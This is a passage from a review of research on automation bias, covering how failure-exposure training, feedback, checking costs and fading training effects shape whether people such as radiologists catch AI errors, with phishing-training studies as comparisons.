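In an earlier experiment with 24 participants, the Berlin laboratory tried the reverse. The alarm always worked, but the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses in training. Bahner and colleagues report that these participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning. But when the aid was silent, they checked no more than the others. The researchers found this second result by exploring the data afterwards, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it is what one would expect if people learn about each function separately.

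Bahner and colleagues regard this specificity as desirable, because an operator who distrusts an unreliable alarm can still make good use of reliable diagnoses. It becomes a problem when a function that the training left out fails, so they recommend that training cover every function of the aid and the ways each can fail. A hospital that shows its radiologists 20 false marks can expect them to get better at dismissing false marks, but not at finding tumours that the software leaves unmarked. Hospitals may be tempted to build a course from false marks alone because these are easy to collect, whereas a tumour that both the software and the reader missed enters the records only if someone finds it later.

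The evidence that practice helps with the failure practised is stronger than the evidence that it does not help with the other failure. With about a dozen students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a fall in commission errors from 75% to 50%. The rates also vary widely between similar experiments. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that only 21% of participants in the reverse experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. Some of them had practised on wrong diagnoses, which should lower the rate. But if half had practised, and practice had protected all of them, the rate among the others would still have been only about 42%, far below 74%. A manager should not assume that any of these percentages would apply to her own staff.

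### How long does one failure keep people alert?

A single failure can have an effect even without a course built around it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), warned 88 engineering students to cross-check every diagnosis, then gave them the same kind of task. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

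| Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had already seen the system give one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow another. But the comparison is based on only 11 errors, and an exact test puts the chance of a difference this large at about one in twenty if the earlier failure had no effect.

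After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid dropped sharply and then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for those without one. A hospital that only asked its staff how much they trusted the software would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off.

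The difference in checking was small, though, and both groups spent about the same time checking. It probably does not explain the whole difference in errors, because some students opened the readings without taking them in. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. The researchers immediately stopped the program and asked what those readings had shown, and four of the five could not answer correctly. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.

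In another experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found the same problem more often. Eighteen students followed a wrong diagnosis, including 11 who had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error had slowed down when a reading did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it had spent no longer than usual. An exercise that rewards people for opening every reading could teach them to click through the evidence without thinking. A better exercise would ask trainees what a reading should show if the diagnosis is right, then let them open it.

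All of these tests took place within hours of the training, but another experiment tested people a week later. In it, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, in which the aid either worked perfectly, gave wrong diagnoses or missed faults. A week later, they all took a three-hour test that included both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. Those who had trained on missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This agrees with the Berlin result and suggests that people who practise on one kind of failure may still be very prone to automation bias when they meet another kind a week later.

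The groups trusted the aid to different degrees at the start of the test, but these differences disappeared during the session. This is a reason not to rely on lowered trust to keep people careful. The benefit of practice may still have lasted, since people in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues kept checking after their trust had recovered.

The same experiment found many more errors after wrong diagnoses than after missed faults, but that is not a reason for radiologists to practise mainly on false marks. An operator who gets no alarm can still see a reading drift out of range, whereas a scan does not change while the radiologist looks at it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a 2026 commentary, Pesapane notes that the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study described earlier looked less often and for less time at cases that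 contained cancer when the AI gave false reassurance. Training on false marks would give radiologists no practice in resisting false reassurance.

### Failures teach little without feedback

People can encounter many errors and learn nothing from them if nobody points them out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of the questions with a chatbot before answering again. In one condition, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the researchers measured whether it could still persuade people in the fifth.

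An unreliable chatbot persuaded participants 21% of the time when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. It persuaded participants who did not see the correct answers 48% of the time, although it had been just as unreliable with them. Without feedback, a chatbot that had always been right was no more persuasive than one that had always been wrong.

A trainer who plants errors in an exercise therefore has to reveal them afterwards, preferably soon after each decision. In the Berlin experiment, the experimenter did this by telling students after each training unit how many faults they had detected. This feedback may have mattered as much as the failures themselves, but every group that experienced the failures also received feedback, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

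Reviewers have a harder task than learning to discount a chatbot that is always wrong. Their tool is usually right, and they have to learn which of its answers to doubt. Jones and colleagues show that people need feedback to adjust at all in such a setting, but their result does not show that people learn to tell good advice from bad.

### Teaching people where an AI errs

More ambitious training tries to teach that. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a short introductory course from a record of cases that people had judged with and without an AI. An algorithm searched the record for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in plain words, and each description became one lesson.

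In the main experiment, people recruited online had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In each lesson, the trainee first judged an example with the AI's answer on the screen, then learned whether that judgement and the AI's answer were correct. Finally, the trainee received a description of the wider group of images that the example belonged to, such as empty highways at night, and advice to use or ignore the AI on images of that kind. At the end, trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

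The comparison group did not take these lessons, but everyone received a card with general facts about the AI, including its accuracy overall and on several types of image. The experiment therefore resembles the Berlin comparison between information and practice. About 50 people in each group judged 20 photographs.

| | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People without AI | 78.5% |
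| People with AI, facts card only | 77.2% |
| People with AI, card and simpler lessons | 80.4% |
| People with AI, card and full lessons | 82.6% |

People given only the card did slightly worse with the AI than the AI did alone. People given the full lessons did better than both the AI alone and people working without it. They classified only about one more photograph in 20 correctly than people given the card, but the difference was statistically significant.

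The simpler lessons used examples and feedback but left out the description of the wider group, and their effect was not statistically significant. This might mean that trainees need someone to state the general rule, but the two kinds of lesson also used different groups of images, and the gap between them could be due to chance. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar et al., 2021), which describes an earlier version of the method, gives some support to stating the rule. Trainees had to describe for themselves where the AI went wrong, and only half got it right. Those who did performed better afterwards, although they may simply have been the more attentive trainees.

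A lesson also has to describe something the reviewer can see before knowing the answer, such as "empty highways at night". The facts card listed the AI's accuracy as only 62% on images with one to four traffic lights, which is of little use to someone still trying to work out whether an image contains any.

It is unclear whether the trainees caught more of the AI's errors, because the main results cover overall accuracy, decision time and how often people pressed a button to adopt the AI's answer. After the full lessons, people pressed the button more often (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%) and decided faster. They may have learned to accept the AI's answer where it was better than theirs. That would make their reliance more appropriate, but it would not necessarily help with errors that nobody notices.

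The method also failed on a second task. Mozannar and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects, with a chatbot's answer and one-sentence explanation. Seven lessons on where the chatbot did well or badly had no effect on accuracy. One possible reason is that, while people can look harder at a blurred photograph, knowing that a chatbot is weak in a subject does not help someone who is also weak in it. The Estonian pupils had the same difficulty with their puzzles.

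*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether people would rely on an AI system more appropriately after "debugging" it to find out where it was unreliable. The results did not support this hypothesis, and the paper warns that dwelling on an AI's weaknesses may cause under-reliance, where people reject good advice. It does not conclude that such exercises are useless.

The number of errors in an exercise probably matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people a diagram-drawing AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, even though people can presumably do easy diagrams without help.

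If software is wrong in one case in 200, a trainee who works through 50 ordinary cases will probably never see an error, so failure-exposure training has to add some. In the Berlin training, the alarm missed two faults in ten. A radiologist who practised at that rate could conclude that her software fails far more often than it does, and start to reject its correct findings. Telling trainees the true error rate before and after the exercise might reduce this risk, but the Berlin experiments offer no evidence either way, because Bahner and colleagues measured students' checking, the faults they missed and the wrong diagnoses they followed, but not how often they rejected a correct diagnosis.

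### Practice for clinicians

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends that clinicians train in simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. This is sensible, but it does not come from a trial comparing such simulations with a warning.

Suitable exercises need not be expensive. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging experiment with 20 radiology residents, used realistic cases written by a language model and reviewed by specialists. The experiment measured automation bias and did not test ways to reduce it, but a teaching hospital could produce practice cases in the same way. The cases were written descriptions of findings, so they could teach a resident to question a wrong risk estimate, but not to search an image after the software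 has failed to mark anything.

Until someone runs such a trial, the case for training clinicians on errors depends heavily on results from the Berlin students. They were young engineers who had never used the simulation and worked with the aid for a few hours. A consultant may have used the same software for three years without noticing a serious error, and two failures in a training room might do less to change her habits. She also knows her task far better than the students knew theirs, which might help her apply the lesson. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects develop over months and years at work, and that it is hard to say how compressing them into hours affected the results.

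Hospitals could also collect practice material from their own work. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line every time they overrule the AI or change their own reading to match it, and argues that after a year the record would show where the tool fails on their own patients. These cases would teach staff more than general examples because the errors come from the software they actually use. But the record would contain only disagreements, so it would leave out every cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed. To practise on those, a hospital would have to go back to the earlier scans of patients whose cancers were diagnosed later.

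## Why do the lessons not carry over into daily work?

A reviewer who leaves a course determined to check the software returns to a job in which most checks find nothing, because the software is nearly always right. Other work is waiting, and she seldom hears about the errors she let through. These conditions can gradually lead her to stop checking, even if she remembers everything she was taught. However, most of the experiments behind this explanation were short, so they are better evidence of how a habit of not checking can form than of how quickly it forms in a hospital.

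### Other tasks take attention from a reliable aid

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review combined complacency and automation bias in a single model based on attention. In this model, a person's initial tendency to watch a particular aid less closely depends on her attitude to technology and the aid's past reliability. If she has nothing else to do, she may check the aid anyway. If other tasks compete for her attention, she gives less of it to the aid, which seems to need it least. She then skips information that would reveal an error, or looks at it without taking it in.

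When a worker accepts an automated aid's output without checking it, usually nothing goes wrong, because the aid was right. She has saved effort, which makes her slightly more likely to skip the check next time. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. If she notices a failure, she becomes more careful again, but a reliable aid rarely fails. An awareness session can change the attitude she starts with, but it cannot remove the other tasks competing for her attention or the weeks in which nothing goes wrong.

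Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether people rely more on an AI as they work through a long series of cases (*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*). Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI suggested an answer for each, and one in every five suggestions was wrong. Among people who did all 50 cases in one sitting, the fitted rate of accepting wrong suggestions rose from about 47% in the first five cases to about 60% in the last five. The time they spent on each case fell by more than half.

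Either tiredness or growing trust could explain this. Hospitals need to know which, because shorter shifts would help with tiredness but not with misplaced trust. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out by giving other participants sessions of only five cases, at least an hour apart. Over-reliance still rose among those who also saw explanations of the AI's suggestions, and fell slightly among those who did not. Overall, the short sessions had no clear benefit. But the four groups were small, and some participants found ten separate sessions annoying, so the experiment does not settle the cause.

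Not all studies found this drift. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) looked for it among people who marked translation errors with the help of AI hints, and concluded from their behaviour over the series that they had not learned an automation bias. The Berlin students followed no more wrong diagnoses after 20 correct ones than after five. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bias also appears without competing tasks, perhaps because the aid's output is hard to verify. The model plausibly explains how carelessness grows, but it does not predict how many uneventful cases it takes.

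### Experience outweighs a warning

Suppose an instructor tells a reviewer that the software is wrong in about 10% of cases. She gives this as much weight as if she had seen ten cases herself, one of them wrong. (Statisticians write this belief as a Beta(1,9) distribution.) As she works, she adds what she sees:

expected error rate = (1 + errors noticed) ÷ (10 + cases seen)

After 100 cases in which she notices no error, she expects an error rate of 1/110, or about 0.9%. At 50 cases a day, the error rate she expected after the warning falls by more than nine tenths in two days.

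The formula counts only the errors she notices, so it records an unchecked error as a success. If the software is wrong in 10 of those 100 cases, her conclusion depends on how many of the 10 errors she catches.

| Errors she notices, out of 10 | Error rate she then expects |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 0.9% |

A reviewer who checks nothing comes to expect only one error for about every 11 the software makes. She underestimates the errors because she doesn't check, and her low estimate gives her a reason to keep skipping the checks.

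If the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, her estimate of 0.9% is almost right. About half of reviewers would encounter no errors in their first 69 cases, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5, and one in ten would encounter none in about 230. These reviewers would be correct to conclude that the instructor exaggerated. A course that overstates the error rate to frighten people into checking is therefore likely to lose their trust within a week.

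The calculation also suggests that a better-founded warning would last longer. If the reviewer had seen test results from 1,000 cases at her own hospital, 100 of them wrong, and gave each case full weight, she would still expect an error rate of 9.1% after another 100 apparently correct outputs.

Real people do not always learn like this. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to decide whether greenhouse gas emissions figures were correct. An AI had supposedly taken the figures from company reports, but the researchers had written them themselves. Each person saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.

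By the formula above, a reviewer who began with three errors should expect an error rate of 31%, compared with 8% for one who began with three correct values. Yet the two groups did about equally well on the remaining seven tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table on its own. Many may also have failed to recognise the early errors, and so could not learn from them.

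Firm beliefs would fit another of their results. About 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI at least a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably later accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. This does not mean that a course should make staff dislike AI, because the researchers measured attitudes but did not change them. Also, four of the seven scored values were wrong, so suspicion helped far more than it would with software that is wrong once in 100 cases.

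### Checking takes hours for each error caught

A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day and needs three minutes to check each output properly would spend two and a half hours a day checking them all. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, she would need 100 checks on average to find one error, which would take five hours.

| Software's error rate | Checks per error | Time per error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 30 minutes |
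| 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |

These figures hold only if she catches every error she checks for. If she recognises only half of them, the times double. An instructor can explain this to her, but the explanation does not shorten the times, which increase as the software improves.

Even a little extra work changes what people do. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants only had to click "incorrect" to reject a value, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, and there was no effect on accuracy in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants.

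Beck and colleagues interpret the missed errors as a mental shortcut. That probably explains some of them, but people who had to supply the right value may also have dropped objections they could not support. The experiment suggests that a radiologist who can accept the software's reading with one click, but has to type a reason to overrule it, will overrule it less often, whether it is right or wrong. In cancer screening, making fewer mistaken corrections but leaving more of the software's errors uncorrected could be harmful even if overall accuracy did not change.

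Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Participants may also have already been trying hard, in which case urging them to try harder would have achieved little.

### When is it reasonable to skip a check?

One could argue that the reviewer is being sensible, not complacent, when she skips a check that isn't worth the time. If she can spend five hours either finding one trivial error or being with patients, she should choose the patients.

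This is correct but incomplete, and it is a good argument against telling staff to verify everything. Suppose 200 of 1,000 mammograms show dense tissue, and the software makes eight of its ten errors on those 200. At three minutes per case, finding each error takes 75 minutes of checking among the dense cases and 20 hours among the other 800. A reviewer who checks every dense case and only a sample of the rest uses her time better than one who checks every case half-heartedly.

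But the argument depends on her knowing where the errors are, which she can learn only from checks, her own or someone else's. The reviewer in the earlier calculation who checked nothing was confident and wrong. She also saves three minutes while a patient bears the risk of a missed tumour. And her employer may be relying on her to review every case when she has, reasonably, stopped doing so. If the hospital does want every output checked, it has to provide the two and a half hours a day this takes.

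### Does time pressure make it worse?

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on software when they are in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

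The researchers counted a reading as automation bias if the pathologist was on the right side of a clinically important threshold without the AI, but followed the AI to the wrong side when using it. This happened in 19 of 280 readings (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The 7% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the much higher error rates in the mammography experiment.

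The countdown did increase average reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. The harmful cases also seemed more serious with the countdown, as the final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. However, a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads shows that a gap this size could easily arise by chance with only 19 cases on each side.

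Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been sensible. The countdown increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when participants worked without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had its help. The experiment was too small to establish that the AI reduced the effect of the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier experiments. People depended more on automation under time pressure in one and less in another. They note that pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases, and that a countdown is a poor imitation of this pressure. Unlike the participants, a radiologist with 80 scans left at the end of the day can decide which ones to rush. The evidence does not yet justify blaming time pressure for most automation bias, or expecting the bias to disappear in an unhurried department.

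### Patients' outcomes do not correct the mistake

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover that a tool is bad by seeing what happens to their patients. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

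The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
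| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians followed the labels and kept believing them, even though they had all the information they needed to find out that the labels were wrong. The 105 physicians in the first experiment afterwards rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, slightly more favourable than neutral.

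The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the problem. In the first experiment, they gave the useful drug to far more of the "highly sensitive" patients than of the others. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who noticed only this difference would think the AI had been right, when the difference came from her own prescriptions. To detect the error, she would have had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

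That cannot explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. Vinas and colleagues point to a different illusion. When people give a treatment often and recovery is common, they see many treated patients recover and credit the drug. At the average rates, a physician would have seen about 16 treated recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients and only eight among the others. But she would also have left about six of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and most of them would have recovered too.

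Some of the physicians' deference may have been appropriate, as Vinas and colleagues accept. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reason not to. But deference is a weak justification for rating a useless drug at 67.6 after observing 60 patients. The study also recruited the physicians online and took their word that they were doctors. The result does not seem specific to AI, since an earlier study by the same group found much the same pattern among anonymous internet users without explicitly presenting the labels as an AI's work.

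Feedback helped in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, where participants could see directly that the chatbot had been wrong. A physician who learns that a patient has recovered, however, still has to work out whether the AI was right, and in practice may not learn the outcome for months, if ever. Sending staff more outcome data is therefore unlikely to be enough, because they need to know which AI outputs were wrong.

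A more critical attitude may not be enough either. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability had a detectable effect on how often they gave the drug. Attitudes did matter in the emissions experiment, so the evidence conflicts. Still, a course that changes only what people think of AI might not change their decisions.

### Looking at the evidence is not the same as using it

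A reviewer can carry out every check the course recommended and still accept the error, as some of the Berlin students did. The emissions experiment suggests one reason. Participants caught 82% of values with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

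Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on correct ones, and they took as long over the tables they misjudged as over those they judged correctly. People had looked at most of the errors that got through but had not understood them. Reminding them to check would not have fixed that, but teaching them the rules might have.

Expert knowledge does not fully solve the problem, because the AI's answer also affects how people judge what they see. The pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues could all estimate tumour cells without help. When they saw the AI's estimate, they shifted their own about halfway towards it on average. They also did this when the AI was inaccurate, though less strongly.

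Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells and a DNA test needs at least 25%. A pathologist working alone would estimate 20%. If the AI estimates 40% and she moves halfway towards it, she reports 30% and sends the sample for the test, which may give a false negative. She never accepted the AI's figure and may well feel that she used her own judgement, so a warning against blindly following AI would not seem to her to apply.

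In 67 of 560 readings, pathologists moved their estimates across the threshold in the AI's direction. They went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times, although the AI made their estimates more accurate on average. Some of these changes would have happened without the AI, since the same person can give different estimates two weeks apart. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how many.

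Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving halfway towards advice is about right when the advice is sound and independent of one's own view. It is hard to know when to move less, because that requires some idea of where the particular AI tends to be wrong.

### Knowledge of the tool's errors goes out of date

Even that knowledge is useful only while the tool stays the same. Suppose the hospital with the 1,000 mammograms has taught its staff that the software does badly on dense tissue, so they check those cases and accept the software's results on the rest. Then the supplier releases an update that nearly fixes that problem but makes the software slightly worse on other images.

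| Errors in 1,000 cases | Dense tissue (checked) | Other images (accepted) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| After the update | 1 | 5 | 6 |

After the update, the software makes fewer errors, but more of them reach patients. If staff catch every error in the cases they check, five errors now get through, up from two. The staff have done what the course taught them, and they will not quickly learn otherwise from experience, because they do not check the cases where the new errors occur.

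General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, changes so fast that lessons about one version may not apply to the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems still failed at some apparently simple tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. Because their abilities are uneven, a doctor cannot safely guess a new version's weaknesses from what she would find difficult herself.

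The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the experimental evidence for the others. Bengio and colleagues describe how the systems changed, but they don't measure whether reviewers kept looking for errors the systems no longer made. Software for reading scans may also change less often than a chatbot. A hospital could test the effect on its own staff by planting the same kinds of error in their work before and after an update and comparing how many they catch.

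## How fast do training effects and unaided skills fade?

Nobody seems to have measured how long training against automation bias lasts, because experiments usually test people within hours of training and rarely more than a week later. The closest evidence comes from training against phishing emails. Staff in one German office had lost nearly two thirds of their gains from a tutorial when tested four to twelve months later. Unaided skills may also fade once people start using an aid, but the only direct evidence is a single study of colonoscopy. These findings are too imprecise to set an interval for refresher training, but they make a single course at the start of a job hard to defend.

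### Few experiments look beyond a week

Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils two days after the workshop, and Sauer and colleagues tested simulator operators after a week. Both gaps are long for this research. Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance mostly measure one-off interactions and seldom follow people as the system's performance and their own reliance change. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for testing what people learn from checking claims with AI, recommends longer follow-ups for anything professionals use repeatedly, because a one-week test cannot establish effects over months.

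A hospital that trains its radiologists every January needs to know how much of the training's effect remains in June. For now, it has to estimate this from evidence on other kinds of training, none of which is fully comparable.

### Yearly courses and simulated phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or handing over a password. Most emails are genuine, just as most AI outputs are correct, and the person who has to notice the bad one is busy with something else. Employers often respond with a yearly course. However, no trusted tool advises employees to click a phishing link, whereas radiologists usually have some trust in their software because it has been right before. Reading scans is also a radiologist's main job, while email distracts nurses from theirs.

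*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test in a hospital setting. It followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. They all had to take a yearly security course of videos and quizzes as well. Due dates depended on when employees had joined, so in any month some had just finished the course and others had taken it nearly a year before.

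Clicking did not become more common in the months after the course, as it should have if the course had protected people and the protection had faded. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), which lowers the odds by about 2% over a year.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the course gave no significant protection. Protection that never fades could also produce a flat line, and the study had no group of employees who had never had to take the course to rule this out. But lasting protection seems unlikely, because in earlier studies they cite, people's scores on security quizzes rose after training and fell back to the old level within four or five months, and in one study within a month. The course may have helped for a few days, which a comparison in 30-day steps would miss.

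The researchers also ran a randomised experiment on training employees immediately after they clicked on a simulated phishing link. In four of the five groups, clicking opened a training page, while the fifth group saw only an error message. The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about a password, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy.

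The 1.7 points understate how much the pages helped the people who saw them, because employees saw a page only after clicking. The share who had clicked at least once rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. If about 30% had already seen a page at the time of an average test, and the pages did not help the rest, the benefit to those who had would be five to six points. That is still modest, but over half of the visits to the pages lasted less than ten seconds.

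People who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who opened one without finishing it. Ho and colleagues doubt that the difference arises only because careful people finish exercises, since people who finished a page of plain text showed no such benefit. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to complete, so the people who finish one may already be more careful than those who finish a page of text.

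Some companies report much larger effects. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), more than 1,300 employees received simulated emails with immediate feedback, and their susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Clicking also fell during the summer holidays, and new employees accounted for about a quarter of the failures despite making up less than a tenth of the workforce. Results depend heavily on who is at work and which email they receive, so the 52% fall could have several causes.

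Repeated failure may not teach people much. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees over nearly four years. Employees who had clicked on one email, and so had seen a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened.

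This estimate conflicts with the small benefit that Ho and colleagues found, which deserves more weight because they assigned people to training at random. But the lasting differences between employees matter for how often refreshers are scheduled. If reviewers of AI output vary as much, a single interval will be too long for some and shorter than others need.

### What a German office remembered after a year

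The best data on how training effects fade come from a state surveying office in Germany. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied a compulsory tutorial there, which lasted three to four hours and covered phishing, passwords and general security. Instructors showed staff example emails, asked them to judge each one and then explained the answer. The tutorial went beyond awareness training because staff practised with feedback.

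The researchers then asked separate groups of staff, at different times, to sort 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. They scored the results with a measure called sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(share of phishing emails recognised) − z(share of genuine emails called phishing)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a score of 0, and so does calling every email phishing, so blanket suspicion does not raise the score. The third column below gives the approximate percentage of correct answers for each d′, assuming a person is equally likely to err in either direction.

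| When tested | People | d′ | Approximate share correct | Initial gain remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | 71% | |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 86% | 100% |
| After 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 79% | 48% |
| After 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 77% | 33% |
| After 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 76% | 27% |
| After 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 78% | 43% |

Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the tutorial's effect wore off after six months, because from then on scores no longer differed significantly from those before the tutorial. But the groups were too small to show that staff had forgotten everything by then. By a rough calculation, the six-month result is consistent with anything from no remaining gain to three quarters of the original gain. If the groups had been four times as large and the averages the same, the results at six, eight and twelve months would all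 have been significant, and the effect would have appeared to last a year.

I would be a mistake, then, to treat six months as the point where memory fails.

The scores look more like a quick loss in the first four months followed by a plateau. The 161 people tested after four months or more averaged 1.48, so a little over a third of the initial gain remained. A difference that large from the pre-tutorial scores would arise by chance about one time in fifty. A later study presented at the NDSS Symposium found a significant benefit at five months and recommended reminders closer to six months than four, but it used the same test of significance to decide when the benefit ends.

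The German staff knew they were looking for phishing, whereas the emails at UC San Diego Health arrived unannounced. Staff may therefore keep some ability to recognise a phishing email for a year but not use it when they are busy. The two courses also differed, so this is only one possible explanation. The unannounced test is the relevant one for a radiologist, because nobody tells her which scans the software has got wrong.

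At six months, some groups received a reminder that took less than ten minutes. Staff scored 1.80 straight after a video reminder and 1.73 after interactive examples, compared with 1.45 without a reminder. Six months later, those who could be traced scored 1.77 and 1.96, compared with 1.55 for colleagues who had never had a reminder. These results are encouraging for such a short exercise, but they come from 17 and 12 people, and the difference between reminded and unreminded staff could easily be due to chance. Straight after the interactive reminder, staff were also more inclined to call any email phishing, which is the same kind of error Reviewer B makes.

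### Debiasing games that still worked two months later

The strongest evidence that one session can last comes from games designed to reduce other biases. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared a computer game with a training video in two experiments. The first covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. The second covered three others, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. City, University of London gives these average reductions in bias:

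| | Straight after | At least two months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment: video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment: game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment: video | 25% | 19% |

The games kept about three quarters of their effect, far more than the German tutorial kept after four months. The videos had a smaller effect at first, but it also lasted. This is evidence against the idea that people quickly forget whatever they have only watched or heard.

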